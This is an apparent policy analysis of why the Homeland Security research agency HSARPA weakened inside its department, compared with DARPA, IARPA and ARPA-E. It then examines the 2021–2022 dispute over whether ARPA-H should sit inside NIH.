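The directorate cut its projects from 250 to 75 between the 2010 and 2012 fiscal years. Fewer projects need not mean less ambitious research, because each may get enough money to solve a harder problem. But the directorate's funding also fell, and in 2012, after Congress took back some earlier appropriations, it was the lowest since the department began. The directorate concentrated on four subjects: biological defence, unclassified cyber security, explosives detection in aviation, and technology for first responders. It also cancelled some multi-year programmes before they finished.

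Congress encouraged the turn towards quick results. In 2011 the House Appropriations Committee said the directorate should give priority to near-term operational projects, and that the reduced funding would change the nature of its research. But the same committee refused the administration's request to move the nuclear detection office's long-term research back to the directorate, partly because it feared the research would get less support there "given the shift in S&T to quicker payoff investments".

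HSARPA also lost the budget line it had gained under Cohen. From 2012 the directorate put most of its research money into a single line called Research, Development and Innovation. The House and Senate committees both objected that this was too vague or would reduce accountability, but the final bill allowed it to let the directorate move money between projects more quickly. This flexibility would suit an ARPA whose own director controlled the money, but this line belonged to the directorate. The final bill's negotiators also wanted the money to go to work that promised improvements "in the near term".

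Funding recovered to $1.22 billion in 2014, and the number of projects rose to more than 100. The directorate restarted some of the research it had paused, so the cuts probably caused some of the caution of 2011 and 2012. But HSARPA did not regain a separate programme for high-risk work. Although O'Toole may well have intended to rebuild the agency, as Bonvillian thinks, the second reading better describes what HSARPA became.

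### The 2018 restructuring

HSARPA still had staff under its own name in November 2016. *HSARPA Program Managers*, a directory on the Department of Homeland Security's website, listed managers working on borders, chemical and biological defence, cyber security, explosives and infrastructure. One manager in the borders division covered subjects including tunnel detection, counterfeit goods, invasive species and the use of pollen as forensic evidence. Some of these projects may have been inventive, but a manager with that many subjects had a different job from a DARPA manager, who builds a programme around one difficult goal. Tunnel detection had been the subject of one of HSARPA's first calls under Cohen, almost ten years earlier.

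In 2018 William Bryan, who was performing the under secretary's duties without Senate confirmation, reorganised the directorate again, dividing it into four offices: mission and capability support, science and engineering, innovation and collaboration, and enterprise services. None of them had HSARPA in its name. Section 307 allowed him to do this without going back to Congress.

Dropping the HSARPA name did not close a distinct high-risk programme, so the work changed less than the organisation chart did. Cohen's version of the agency had already gone, and by 2018 HSARPA had been the directorate's general research group for about eight years.

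### HSARPA in 2025 and 2026

HSARPA still exists in law, with a director's post and a fund, but it is unclear whether anyone holds the post or works under the agency's name. Since 2017 the department has sorted most of its appropriations by component and by broad purpose, such as operations or research. An office within the S&T Directorate could therefore have staff and money without appearing in the main budget categories. HSARPA has no visible ring-fenced budget in those categories, so a reader cannot tell from them whether Congress is funding it.

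The administration requested $759 million for the whole directorate for the 2026 fiscal year, $17 million more than the year before, according to GovWin's *Department of Homeland Security FY 2026 Budget Request Highlights*, a summary for government contractors. That is still almost a fifth less than the directorate received in 2009, even before adjusting for inflation. The research priorities in the request included cyber security and AI.

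The timing of funding was also a problem. Congress funded the department for 2025 through a full-year continuing resolution, a law that broadly extends the previous year's funding. It did not pass the department's 2026 appropriations until 30 April 2026, seven months into the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). In earlier years, the directorate could not start new programmes under continuing resolutions. If the same restriction applied in 2025 and 2026, a programme manager with a three-year term could have lost much of it waiting for permission to start.

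For 2027 the administration requested $375 million under the research and development heading for the whole department, including components outside the S&T Directorate. That is 0.38 percent of the department's discretionary request. The figure excludes most salaries and running costs, so it cannot be compared directly with the directorate's $759 million. Even if HSARPA controlled the full $375 million, it would have only about a tenth of DARPA's 2021 budget.

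## Was its place in the department what weakened HSARPA?

HSARPA's place in the department did weaken it, but mainly because the agency seldom had its own money and each new under secretary could change its purpose. Its position inside the department, two levels below the secretary, probably mattered less. Its home and its director's reporting line stayed the same in law throughout, but by 2014 it had gone from an ordinary contracting office to a small high-risk programme and then to a large applied research group. The fixed position may have left HSARPA exposed to these changes, but it cannot explain their timing.

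The rival explanations for HSARPA's weakness are the rush to build a new department after 2001, the inability of the department's components to state or buy what they needed, frequent changes of leader, and pressure from Congress for quick results. None is completely separate from placement, because HSARPA would have had different users and congressional committees to satisfy under a different parent.

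### What outside reviewers found

The department's components and first responders (such as police and fire services) seem to have been unhappy with HSARPA's parent directorate in the early years. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Department of Homeland Security Science and Technology Directorate* (2009) describes their complaints that the directorate paid too little attention to its customers and did research for its own sake. Congress ordered this review in 2007, and a panel of experts in public management and its staff interviewed more than 200 people for it. If the department's immediate needs absorbed HSARPA, the people with those needs should have been fairly happy with the directorate.

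These complaints were about the whole directorate, and the panel does not say how many people made them. When Cohen's directorate reviewed its projects in 2006, it found that none of HSARPA's was "revolutionary" and moved them to other portfolios. Cohen had some reason to be harsh, since he was about to replace the old structure. Still, the early HSARPA may well have been funding conventional research that its users did not especially want, which is worse than the common verdict suggests.

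The panel also reports that the smaller HSARPA Cohen created had 18 active projects in 2008 and ended five of them that year. One official said it was the only office in the directorate that stopped projects that were not producing results. By comparison, the directorate had reviewed 167 programmes around the time of the 2006 reorganisation and ended about 15, mostly because they had no customer. So for a short time HSARPA behaved like an ARPA in at least one important way while still part of the department.

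HSARPA had less to show in finished technology. In two years, the department's operating agencies took over one of its projects, a forensic camera, which went to the Transportation Security Administration for further development. Two years is too short to judge research in which most projects fail and a prototype could take up to five years, though this would be a poor result for a purchasing office. The projects were also small. If HSARPA had divided its $33 million for 2008 equally among 18 projects, each would have received about $1.8 million.

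Other outside reviews add little about HSARPA itself. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked mainly at whether the department coordinated its research. Its 2012 audit found research in 12 components besides the S&T Directorate and called the department's efforts "fragmented and overlapping", according to the Congressional Research Service. *Homeland Security Research and Development*, a later Congressional Research Service briefing, reports that the GAO saw improvement in 2019 but noted that some components still did not take full part. That same year, however, the department's inspector general found that the directorate was still not coordinating research effectively. The House Homeland Security Committee also judged the directorate's accountability and internal procedures insufficient, but it drew on the 2009 review and so does not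 independently confirm it.

All these reviewers were judging a research directorate, and some of their standards fit an ARPA badly. The 2009 panel criticised the directorate as insular because its staff often funded laboratories they already knew, without a competition. It recommended competitive peer review for basic research and for other awards where appropriate. This was sensible advice for a directorate that sent about a quarter of its basic research money to the national laboratories, but an ARPA programme manager who picks a team on personal judgement would look insular by the same standard.

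### Who chose HSARPA's projects

HSARPA's distance from the secretary is weak evidence that its placement was the problem, since DARPA's director was no closer to the defence secretary in 2021. Access to the under secretary may have been a bigger problem. By 2009 he had 20 people reporting directly to him, and the National Academy of Public Administration warned that this made delays and bottlenecks more likely.

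Control over projects mattered more than access. In August 2008 the inspector general criticised Cohen for choosing both HSARPA's first projects under the new structure and the teams to carry them out, because this could look like a conflict of interest. The inspector general recommended that HSARPA's director make these choices instead.

The directorate replied that it already had a process. The director made recommendations, an internal board could suggest changes, and the under secretary then took the proposals to the Technology Oversight Group for approval and funding. The department's deputy secretary chaired this group. Its other members were the under secretaries for management and for national protection, and the under secretary for science and technology, who had no vote. On this account, the officials with the final say over HSARPA's riskiest research did not run research themselves.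 A programme official told the 2009 panel instead that the under secretary made the final decision and then briefed the group. On either account, HSARPA's director lacked the DARPA director's power to approve programmes.

The director did not fully control the staff either, because managers of HSARPA's projects reported both to him and to the head of a technical division. A manager whose division wanted a product for the Border Patrol could have had two bosses who judged the work by different standards.

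HSARPA lacked the authority to start a programme once its own director was convinced. Having the director report to the secretary instead of an under secretary would not have solved this, because a secretary can overrule a project just as easily and has less time to understand it.

### The limits of a separate budget line

The case that too little money weakened HSARPA is stronger. At the time of the 2009 review, about 4 percent of the directorate's funds went to HSARPA's high-risk portfolio. Officials told the panel that they set this share partly by judging how much spending the components would tolerate on research that did not meet their near-term needs. They also thought the department had to set the money aside because both the components and Congress were "risk averse".

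This is probably the best direct evidence that operational demand weakened HSARPA. The components could affect its size without taking over its projects, because the directorate expected them to object if it grew. A budget line reserved some money for high-risk work, but people who preferred other work still influenced the amount.

Research offices elsewhere in the department are a useful comparison because they shared HSARPA's secretary and its early difficulties. The Coast Guard kept its own research programme after Congress twice refused, in fiscal years 2005 and 2006, to let the department move the programme into the S&T Directorate. Of the 12 components in the government audit, only the Coast Guard and the nuclear detection office had explicit appropriations for research in 2012.

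However, a separate budget did not always protect a research programme. The Transportation Security Administration had requested its own research money, but the directorate still absorbed its research. The nuclear detection office had its own budget and reported to the secretary, but the department still merged it into a new office for countering weapons of mass destruction in December 2017. By then it had been separate for 12 years, about three times as long as HSARPA had a distinct role. Its budget and reporting line may not fully explain why it lasted longer, because it also had a narrower subject than HSARPA and the backing of a presidential directive.

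### A new department with inexperienced customers

The Department of Homeland Security combined 22 agencies and more than 170,000 employees. In January 2004, about half of the S&T Directorate's staff were contractors or on loan from elsewhere. Senior officials could easily overlook the directorate's problems. *Rethinking Research, Development, and Acquisition for Homeland Security* (Carafano and Weitz, 2007) noted that two early efforts to rethink the department, one by outside think tanks and one by Secretary Michael Chertoff, paid little attention to the directorate.

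A difficult start would explain HSARPA's slow hiring and Bolka's wish to build an organisation before taking large risks. But if the department's newness had been the main cause of HSARPA's weakness, the agency should have become more ambitious as the department settled down. Instead, it lost its distinct role in 2010, after seven years of operation.

The components remained weak customers for longer. Most had no research budgets before they joined the department and were used to buying finished products. Some did not take the new process very seriously. One component changed its representative on the product teams three times in less than a year. An official also told the 2009 panel that the directorate could not write a proper strategic plan because the department had not set clear enough goals for what its components should be able to do.

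The directorate asked components to sign an agreement for each of the product teams' projects, confirming that they wanted the result. The agreements were not binding and either side could end them at any time, but components had signed only 49 of 114 in the 2009 fiscal year. Five of the 12 teams had no signed agreements. The teams' budgets were fixed, so a component lost nothing by refusing to sign.

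The components were not solely to blame. Some complained that they had received no products from the directorate in five years, which gave them little reason to spend staff time planning new ones. Components with staff dedicated to the teams reported more influence and were more satisfied. The Transportation Security Administration had one person working full time on the teams, and the Office of Infrastructure Protection had an office of seven. This suggests that part of the problem was practical and that the department could have fixed it.

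Customers short of money and staff can hurt an ARPA even when they do not choose its research. If HSARPA had built an excellent tunnel detector, a DHS component would still have needed money to buy it and staff to run it. But weak demand does not explain why HSARPA's director lacked control over projects or why the directorate gave him so little to spend, so it explains the shortage of results better than the shortage of ambition.

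The later turn to quick results did not clearly solve the problem. At a House hearing in 2017, a former under secretary said the directorate had moved from long-term basic research to "near-term operational impact". An industry witness at the same hearing said some in the industry thought the directorate's programmes seldom had much effect on what components did or bought. The witness was only reporting a perception, but there is a real danger that an ARPA will give up long-term work to serve its parent's working units and still produce little they use.

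### Changes of leader and demands from Congress

HSARPA's role changed in 2006 and again in 2010, both times after a change in the directorate's leadership. McQueary announced his resignation in 2005, and two acting under secretaries served between him and Cohen. By April 2014 the Senate had confirmed four under secretaries in 11 years. Bonvillian adds that the first Trump administration moved away from O'Toole's attempt to re-establish HSARPA.

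Staff and customers in the department told the National Academy of Public Administration that they doubted the product teams would survive a change of leadership. The department had already postponed a January 2009 meeting of the Technology Oversight Group until a new under secretary took office.

Turnover and a law that left HSARPA's role open together weakened the agency, and the open role is a matter of placement. Turnover alone doesn't fully explain the damage, because DARPA also changes its directors and managers often. A new DARPA director may cut a whole field of research, but DARPA still funds high-risk projects, whereas a new under secretary at homeland security could decide that HSARPA should do something else entirely.

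There is also good evidence that Congress put pressure on HSARPA. Congress gave it much less in 2008 than the department had requested, so the department was not the only source of operational demand. An independent HSARPA might have met the same resistance.

But in the 2011 fiscal year, Congress cut the S&T Directorate's funding while giving the energy department's ARPA-E nearly as much as in each of the previous two years, according to Bonvillian and Van Atta. One possible reason is that Congress funded ARPA-E by name, so its supporters could see a proposed cut and fight it.

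An agency's place in government also affects which members of Congress have the most influence over it. Congress divides its spending bills among subcommittees, roughly by department, so HSARPA's money came from members who also had to fund border agents and disaster relief and who already distrusted the S&T Directorate. The House committee refused to move long-term nuclear detection research into the directorate, which suggests that it was willing to protect such research in the department but did not trust the directorate with it.

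### IARPA's security parent

IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Agency, helps test whether placing an ARPA inside a security organisation is enough to make it fail. It began work in 2007 inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which was then about two years old. Its first director, Lisa Porter, was a former DARPA programme manager who copied DARPA's methods.

IARPA had about 25 programme managers. A manager proposed a programme, and the director and deputy director decided quickly whether to fund it. The manager then wrote the call for proposals, led the review of the bids and ran the programme within its budget. HSARPA's managers had far less control in all three of the agency's forms. Most of this account comes from Jason Matheny, IARPA's director in 2017, whom Bonvillian cites.

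IARPA often paid several teams to work on the same problem and scored them on the same measures. About a quarter of its budget went to independent testing. Every six months, senior staff, outside technical reviewers and the agencies that might use the results considered whether each team and the programme as a whole should continue. IARPA typically dropped at least one team in each phase.

The testing also helped IARPA work with the intelligence agencies that used its tools, because they could judge a new tool by independent results instead of trusting the team that built it. IARPA involved these agencies from the time managers pitched their programmes, and usually agreed plans for handing over the technology in the second or third year. It also had a full-time chief of technology transition, because the intelligence agencies lacked the Defense Department's large network of laboratories and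 contractors.

IARPA also had plenty of contact with users, so it is hard to argue that such contact weakened HSARPA. At IARPA, though, program managers proposed the ideas and the director decided on them, while at HSARPA a portfolio manager or a component head had often already chosen the problem. Who can start a project probably matters more than how early users hear about it.

By 2017, 70 percent of IARPA's programmes past their midpoint had passed at least one technology to an intelligence agency. The figure is encouraging, but a programme could count as a success if one agency took one tool from it, even if the main goal failed. The figure also excludes programmes that IARPA ended before their midpoint. It came from IARPA's own director, and outsiders can seldom check how much an intelligence agency uses a technology. It isn't comparable with HSARPA's one camera from 18 projects, because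 those were single projects and had had at most two years.

Most of IARPA's research was unclassified, even though its parent was a security organisation. Foreign researchers could take part, and teams could publish in peer-reviewed journals without restrictions. About a third of the funding went to universities and colleges. But the security rules slowed hiring. Programme managers needed a high-level clearance before they could start, and getting one took several months and sometimes more than a year. DARPA and ARPA-E pride themselves on hiring quickly, and a good candidate with another offer may not wait that long.

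IARPA's parent, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, is unusual among security bodies because it mainly coordinates intelligence agencies rather than running operations such as airport checkpoints or coastal patrols. Most of those agencies belong to other departments, so the agencies that want IARPA's products are mostly outside the chain of command above its director. HSARPA's under secretary, by contrast, served the same secretary as the heads of Homeland Security's components and had to keep their support for his budget.

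IARPA shows that an ARPA can work in the security part of government without its managers losing their discretion. It is weaker evidence that this would hold in a ministry with large operating units of its own. The figures are also from 2017, and a later director of national intelligence might not want the same arrangement.

### ARPA-E and ARPA-I before they had money

ARPA-E's director answers to the secretary of energy, so the agency has the short reporting line that critics might have wanted for HSARPA. It also has fewer internal customers. The energy department has no armed services to buy early versions of a technology, as the Defense Department does, so ARPA-E has to rely on companies and investors to take its work further. Its managers therefore face less operational demand but have more trouble getting a good prototype into use.

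HSARPA's parent department contained many working units with urgent needs, but those units often lacked the money or staff to adopt new technology. HSARPA faced demands like those DARPA would face from the armed services, without customers who could buy on the same scale.

Creating an agency by law also achieves little until it has money. Congress established ARPA-E in 2007 but did not fund it until the economic stimulus law of 2009, so it had no research programme for about two years. In 2021 Congress also authorised ARPA-I, an ARPA for transport infrastructure, inside the Department of Transportation, but the law did not appropriate money for it. A better reporting line would have made no difference to either agency at that stage.

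Even after it had money, ARPA-E was much smaller than DARPA, with about a tenth of its funding in 2018, according to Bonvillian's *DARPA and its ARPA-E and IARPA clones*. Bonvillian thought ARPA-E was building a good record and noted that it had published three detailed studies of its results. An agency's studies of its own impact are not the strongest evidence. But they at least show outsiders which projects it counts as successes, and HSARPA left no comparable record.

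### Too few agencies to isolate the cause

The four agencies differed in several important ways at once. The table shows the number of programme managers at each agency in 2017, except for HSARPA, where it shows the number its deputy director planned in 2003.

| | DARPA | IARPA | ARPA-E | HSARPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Defense | National intelligence office | Energy | Homeland security |
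| Started work | 1958 | 2007 | 2009 | 2003 |
| Programme managers | about 100 | about 25 | about 15 | 20 to 35 |
| Main users | Armed services | Intelligence agencies | Energy companies | Components and first responders |
| Usual route into use | Military purchases | Direct transfer to agencies | Companies and investors | Components' purchasing programmes |

If HSARPA had gone to another department and done better, the cause might have been the different reporting line, a larger budget, more capable users, a different subcommittee or a good first director. With only four agencies and at least five possible causes, comparing the agencies can't settle which cause mattered most. The changes within HSARPA are more informative because its parent department stayed the same, but the under secretary, the budget and the mission changed together.

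The choice of cases also makes the ARPA model look safer than it is. Bonvillian concluded in 2018 that ARPA-E and IARPA had made the DARPA model "a proven one". He left HSARPA out of the evaluation because, he said, O'Toole's effort to re-establish it made it in practice a more recent copy of the model. His 2019 chapter, which reuses much of the 2018 article, instead cites HSARPA's operational problems. It was reasonable to say that HSARPA had never properly tried the model. But if researchers exclude every ARPA whose parent organisation prevented it from working as intended, they can learn from the rest that the model works under a supportive parent organisation, but very little about how often a government provides one.

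## Why was there a dispute over putting ARPA-H inside NIH?

The dispute was about whether ARPA-H could belong to NIH and still work differently from it. Both sides wanted an ARPA for health and accepted that NIH's usual way of funding research would not produce one. The Biden administration thought special rules and a strong director could keep ARPA-H distinct. Opponents, led by senior House Democrats and former DARPA officials, thought NIH would turn ARPA-H into something like another of its institutes. The agency had no staff yet, so neither side could point to results.

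### From HARPA to a $6.5 billion request

The idea came from the Suzanne Wright Foundation, a pancreatic cancer charity, which pitched a health ARPA called HARPA to President Trump in 2017. Politico reported in July 2021 that critics found the plan too narrow, and that a proposal for HARPA to track mentally ill people to prevent mass shootings proved too controversial. Two people told Politico that Francis Collins, NIH's director, had also questioned the need for HARPA. Collins said the Covid-19 pandemic and President Biden's support had helped change his mind.

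In its fiscal 2022 budget request, the administration asked for $6.5 billion for ARPA-H to spend over three years. It wanted the agency inside NIH, which had a budget of about $42 billion. ARPA-H would have no laboratories of its own, and most of its money would go to companies, universities and non-profit institutes. Possible projects included vaccines against common cancers and ways of delivering a drug to any chosen organ.

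Eric Lander (the White House's top science official), Collins and colleagues made the case in June 2021 in *A DARPA-like culture at NIH can drive biomedical and health advances*. They argued that some promising ideas had no natural funder. NIH traditionally favoured incremental research, and companies needed a return soon enough to satisfy investors, so an idea could be too risky for NIH and too unprofitable for companies.

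### The administration's case

Lander and colleagues concluded that ARPA-H should be a division of NIH because ARPA-H's managers would need close contact with NIH's large body of biomedical knowledge. DARPA mostly builds engineered systems for one customer, but ARPA-H's projects would have to work in the human body, which scientists understand far less well.

This only follows if managers outside NIH would find it much harder to get the same help, which is doubtful. The same article called for ARPA-H to work on complex projects with the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, and the agency that runs Medicare, neither of which is part of NIH. It also called for advice from DARPA, which is in another department. If ARPA-H could work with all of them, it could probably work with NIH's scientists from outside NIH too. Colleagues find it easier to talk informally, but the administration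 gave up some of that advantage when it later decided to keep ARPA-H off NIH's campus.

Collins also told the Washington Post that putting ARPA-H outside NIH would be "a big mistake", as the health care research firm Advisory Board (2021) reported. He expected this to lead to duplicate administration and rivalry over who was doing which part of a project.

An agency can manage duplicate research whether it sits inside or outside NIH. The Congressional Research Service noted that government auditors had examined the same concern about ARPA-E and found that it had practices to manage overlap. Some competition may even help, as at IARPA, which often paid several teams to work on the same problem. Duplicate administration is a more straightforward cost, because a separate agency would need its own personnel, contracting and computing staff or an agreement to borrow another organization's.

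The administration's best argument was about speed. Sudip Parikh, head of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, called NIH the "worst possible place to put ARPA-H except for everywhere else in the government". In STAT's *Lawmakers and a Pelosi aide turn lobbyist to push for new health agency's independence*, he said that NIH's parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), could not immediately hire people or sign contracts for a new agency. He thought the first contract could take up to two years without NIH's help. ARPA-H's first appropriation, in March 2022, was due to expire in September 2024, so a two-year delay would have used up most of the time it had to commit the money.

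Parikh may well have been right about the delay. But a slow start is by itself a reason to borrow NIH's services for a few years, not to put ARPA-H there permanently. HHS could perhaps have asked NIH to provide those services to a separate agency.

### The case for a separate agency

Anna Eshoo, who chaired the House health subcommittee, and Rosa DeLauro, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, became the leading advocates of independence in Congress. Put together, the arguments on their side run like this:

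1. An ARPA needs unusual practices, such as ending projects that miss their milestones.
2. NIH has strong habits of its own, built around grants and peer review, and they make it cautious.
3. A small unit tends to pick up the habits of the large organisation around it.
4. ARPA-H would therefore come to fund the kind of research NIH already funds.

The administration accepted most of the first two points. Collins told Politico that NIH's process was "a little slow, maybe a little conservative" and the worry about its culture was valid. He promised that ARPA-H would not become "the 28th institute". Lander and colleagues called DARPA's approach radically different from NIH's standard one and wanted "a healthy skepticism" to keep ARPA-H from becoming a typical institute.

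The real disagreement was therefore about the third point, and neither side had much evidence about it. Sampat and Cook-Deegan (2021), two scholars of biomedical research policy, reviewed the arguments while Congress was considering the proposal. They knew of no strong evidence on whether the benefits of being close to NIH would outweigh the risk of "cultural contagion".

"Contagion" could refer to any of four dangers. NIH's review committees could reject risky projects, but Congress exempted ARPA-H from NIH's peer-review requirements in March 2022. NIH's director could overrule ARPA-H's, which a different reporting line could prevent. Former NIH staff could bring their old habits with them, which limits on recruitment could address. Finally, NIH's personnel and contracting offices could be slow. That is harder to fix through legislation, because shared services were a main reason for choosing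 NIH.

The case for making ARPA-H independent of NIH got much of its authority from former DARPA officials. They included two former directors, Regina Dugan and Arati Prabhakar, and Geoffrey Ling, who had led DARPA's biotechnology office and co-written the original white paper for a health ARPA. STAT reported that many scientists with links to the ARPAs had publicly favoured independence and that none had argued for putting the agency inside NIH.

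These people knew what an ARPA needs, so their agreement should carry some weight. But none of them had seen an ARPA tried inside NIH, and people who have worked in the same few agencies may share the same assumptions. A former head of DARPA, quoted by Sampat and Cook-Deegan, warned that the model fails if it is "tightly integrated into its parent organization". Collins could have agreed with that, since he also wanted ARPA-H to be distinct, and DARPA itself is part of the Defense Department.

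Keith Yamamoto, a science policy leader at the University of California San Francisco, doubted that anyone with the vision to build ARPA-H would agree to lead it if they had to report to NIH's director. This was a good objection to that reporting line, but it did not rule out making ARPA-H legally part of NIH.

### Which part of DARPA's position to copy

DARPA is inside the Defense Department but separate from the armed services. Its nearest equivalent in health would be an agency inside HHS but separate from NIH, which is what Eshoo proposed. This seems a better argument for her side than the general one about culture, because DARPA's arrangement had lasted for more than 60 years.

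The comparison is imperfect because NIH would not be ARPA-H's main customer, whereas the armed services are DARPA's. ARPA-H's users would be patients, doctors, hospitals, drug companies and insurers, most of them outside government. NIH therefore had less reason than the Coast Guard or the Border Patrol to press an ARPA for a finished product, and was more likely to do harm by making ARPA-H cautious.

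Pressure for quick results would come from elsewhere, including Congress. Frank Pallone, who chaired the House committee responsible for Eshoo's bill, hoped ARPA-H would lead to new treatments and cures for cancer, diabetes and other conditions within five years. Patient groups had also begun to compete for the agency's attention. The first proposal named cancer, Alzheimer's and diabetes, and campaigners soon persuaded Congress to add amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Patient groups could lobby ARPA-H just as easily if it was outside NIH.

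### Would NIH already have done it?

Someone outside government who knew about the planning argued against putting ARPA-H inside NIH, telling Politico, "If NIH were capable of doing this, it would have done it."

NIH had done some work of this kind, so the claim is wrong if taken literally. When NIH began the Human Genome Project in 1990, nobody had the technology to finish it. The project led to the necessary inventions and ended ahead of schedule, and the cost of reading a human genome eventually fell from $3 billion to about $500. During the pandemic, NIH set up RADx within weeks, a programme that screened many ideas for Covid-19 tests and supported 32 new technologies. Together, these technologies provided two million tests a day by June 2021.

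These examples come from Lander and colleagues, who were not neutral, since two of the four led NIH and the other two were planning ARPA-H at the White House. But they admitted that such programmes had needed "bespoke solutions and herculean efforts" because NIH "lacks a regular framework" for them. So NIH could do ambitious, closely managed work when its leaders made an exception, but its ordinary procedures did not regularly produce it.

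That is a good reason to create an ARPA, but it does little to settle where to put one. DARPA developed the stealth aircraft even though the Air Force, which is in the same department, did not want it. A parent body can host an ARPA without being good at its work, as long as it funds the ARPA's managers and leaves them alone. To show that NIH could not host ARPA-H, the critics needed cases in which NIH had stifled a unit that worked differently.

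The National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences, an NIH institute that dates from 2011, tries to turn discoveries into treatments. One part of it, the Cures Acceleration Network, had aims close to ARPA-H's, but nearly 90 percent of the centre's resources went to a network of clinical research centres and a drug-screening hub. Lander and colleagues used this figure to show that ARPA-H would not duplicate the centre. Critics of placing ARPA-H inside NIH might have made more of the example by arguing that NIH already had a small unit resembling an ARPA and had not expanded it. The evidence is only suggestive, because Congress also has a say in NIH's budget and the article does not explain why the Cures Acceleration Network stayed small.

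Andy Harris, a Republican congressman, drew the opposite conclusion from NIH's past. He told the health secretary that if ARPA-H was only going to do advanced translational research, NIH could already do that. His argument has a similar weakness, because NIH may not do routinely what it can do with a heroic effort.

Sampat and Cook-Deegan offer a closer historical parallel. Around 1970, campaigners for a "War on Cancer" wanted a separate agency because they thought NIH too cumbersome for research with fixed goals and deadlines. James Shannon, NIH's long-serving director, opposed them, arguing that cancer research benefited from work on other diseases. The National Cancer Act of 1971 was a compromise that kept the National Cancer Institute in NIH but gave it a presidentially appointed director, an outside panel and a "bypass budget", meaning a budget request that did not go through NIH's leadership.

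Sampat and Cook-Deegan thought similar protections might suit ARPA-H. The episode shows that Congress can give part of NIH unusual independence, but not that the cancer institute took more risks as a result, which is what someone designing an ARPA would want to know.

### Becerra's choice

Congress acted more slowly and provided less money than the administration had hoped. In July 2021 a House subcommittee approved $3 billion for ARPA-H, less than half of the administration's request. The final spending law, which Biden signed on 15 March 2022, provided $1 billion.

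The law put the money in a new HHS account and let the health secretary, Xavier Becerra, move the agency to any part of his department within 30 days. He had to give Congress at least 15 days' notice, so he had to choose by 30 March. Tom Cole, a Republican on the Appropriations Committee, later explained that appropriators provide money but do not design agencies, so they had to leave many basic decisions to the secretary. The Good Science Project, which campaigns for better research funding, criticised the law for giving one person this choice without any criteria.

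Both sides then had a short time to persuade Becerra. On 25 March DeLauro and Eshoo met him, together with Yamamoto, Dugan and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's top domestic policy aide. Pelosi had also told the White House she wanted ARPA-H to be independent. But Collins, who had retired from NIH in December, was now Biden's science adviser. STAT questioned whether the choice was really Becerra's, because Biden had wanted ARPA-H in NIH from the beginning and cabinet secretaries seldom defy the president.

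On 30 March Becerra notified Congress that ARPA-H would be in NIH and that its director would report to him. The next day he told House appropriators that the agency would use NIH's administrative services, such as human resources, but would be located outside the NIH campus, according to the AAMC, which represents American medical schools.

This was a partial concession to the critics, since it separated ARPA-H's reporting line from its legal home and answered Yamamoto's objection about recruiting a director. Eshoo still called the decision "an opportunity squandered" and said Becerra had relied on a bureaucratic structure.

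She had some reason to distrust the arrangement. When HHS formally transferred ARPA-H to NIH in April, it delegated to NIH's director the authority to administer and fund the agency and appoint its staff, according to Law Street Media's *HHS Announces Establishment of New Research Agency Under NIH*. This could have been a formality that let NIH's offices process the paperwork, but it also meant that ARPA-H's director would answer to one official while another held formal powers over money and hiring. HSARPA had a similar problem in its first years, when its director ran projects with money that another office controlled.

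In May Becerra established the agency and appointed Adam Russell, a former DARPA official, as its acting deputy director. BioCentury's *ARPA-H to be independent of NIH while residing within it* (2022) reported that HHS now described ARPA-H as an "independent entity within" NIH.

### The House and Senate bills

Congress could still overrule Becerra. Eshoo had introduced a bill for a separate agency, H.R. 5585, in October 2021, and her committee now added a requirement to move ARPA-H out of NIH within 180 days. In the Senate, Democrat Patty Murray and Republican Richard Burr had proposed an agency inside NIH, and their text became part of a larger pandemic bill, S. 3799.

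| | Becerra's decision | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal home | NIH | Separate division of HHS | NIH |
| Director reports to | Health secretary | Health secretary | NIH director |
| Location | Off NIH's campus | Off NIH's campuses | Off NIH's campus and away from the Washington area |

Becerra agreed with the House about who could give ARPA-H orders. The Senate bill gave that role to NIH's director, but it would have put the agency far from NIH and barred ARPA-H's director from hiring anyone who had worked at NIH in the previous three years. These safeguards might have kept ARPA-H from adopting NIH's habits, but they would not have stopped NIH's director from overruling a programme. The hiring ban would also have excluded some of the experts whom Collins wanted ARPA-H to draw on.

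The House bill would also have protected the agency by letting ARPA-H's director testify to Congress without first submitting the testimony to anyone in government for approval, as long as the director made clear that the views were personal. This clause would have helped a director whose secretary was undermining the agency, but it might have annoyed a secretary who was inclined to protect it. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2022) strongly supported passing the bill but objected to the clause. It also said that using NIH's existing infrastructure would be the most efficient way to run ARPA-H.

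The House passed the bill on 22 June by 336 votes to 85, according to Congress Docket, a website that tracks legislation. Its supporters had different reasons for wanting a separate agency. In the debate, Eshoo praised DARPA's autonomy (Congressional Record, 2022). Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the senior Republican on the committee, complained that NIH lacked transparency about the research it funded and the origins of Covid-19. Cole liked the bill partly because he thought it would protect NIH's own research. The bill also limited ARPA-H to six programme offices, capped its administrative spending at 15 percent and banned awards to organisations in China and Russia. These provisions helped to win Republican votes.

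Some supporters did not care much about placement. Diana DeGette, a Democrat, and Fred Upton, a Republican, had written an earlier bill that put ARPA-H inside NIH, but both spoke in favor of Eshoo's bill. Upton said that the agency had to be lean, independent and nimble "wherever this entity is finally located". The House and Senate disagreed over placement more than the two parties did.

That summer's spending proposals split the same way. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $2.75 billion for an ARPA-H in the secretary's office, while the Senate committee's chair proposed $1 billion for one in NIH but away from the main campus. In December 2022 Congress chose an arrangement close to Becerra's, putting ARPA-H in NIH but having its director report to the secretary.

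### The fear for NIH's budget

NIH's supporters also worried that ARPA-H would take money from existing research. Cole welcomed the House bill's provisions for coordination because he did not want ARPA-H to "duplicate or cannibalize" the work of other agencies, especially NIH. Sampat and Cook-Deegan suggested a cynical reading, that NIH might want ARPA-H inside it to avoid competing for money with a new agency that patients and politicians liked.

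Putting ARPA-H inside NIH would not have stopped the two from competing for money, and it could have made the competition harder to see. In July 2021 the House subcommittee proposed a $6.5 billion increase for NIH, but nearly half of it, $3 billion, would have gone to ARPA-H. Upton feared the opposite, that other agencies would siphon off ARPA-H's money.

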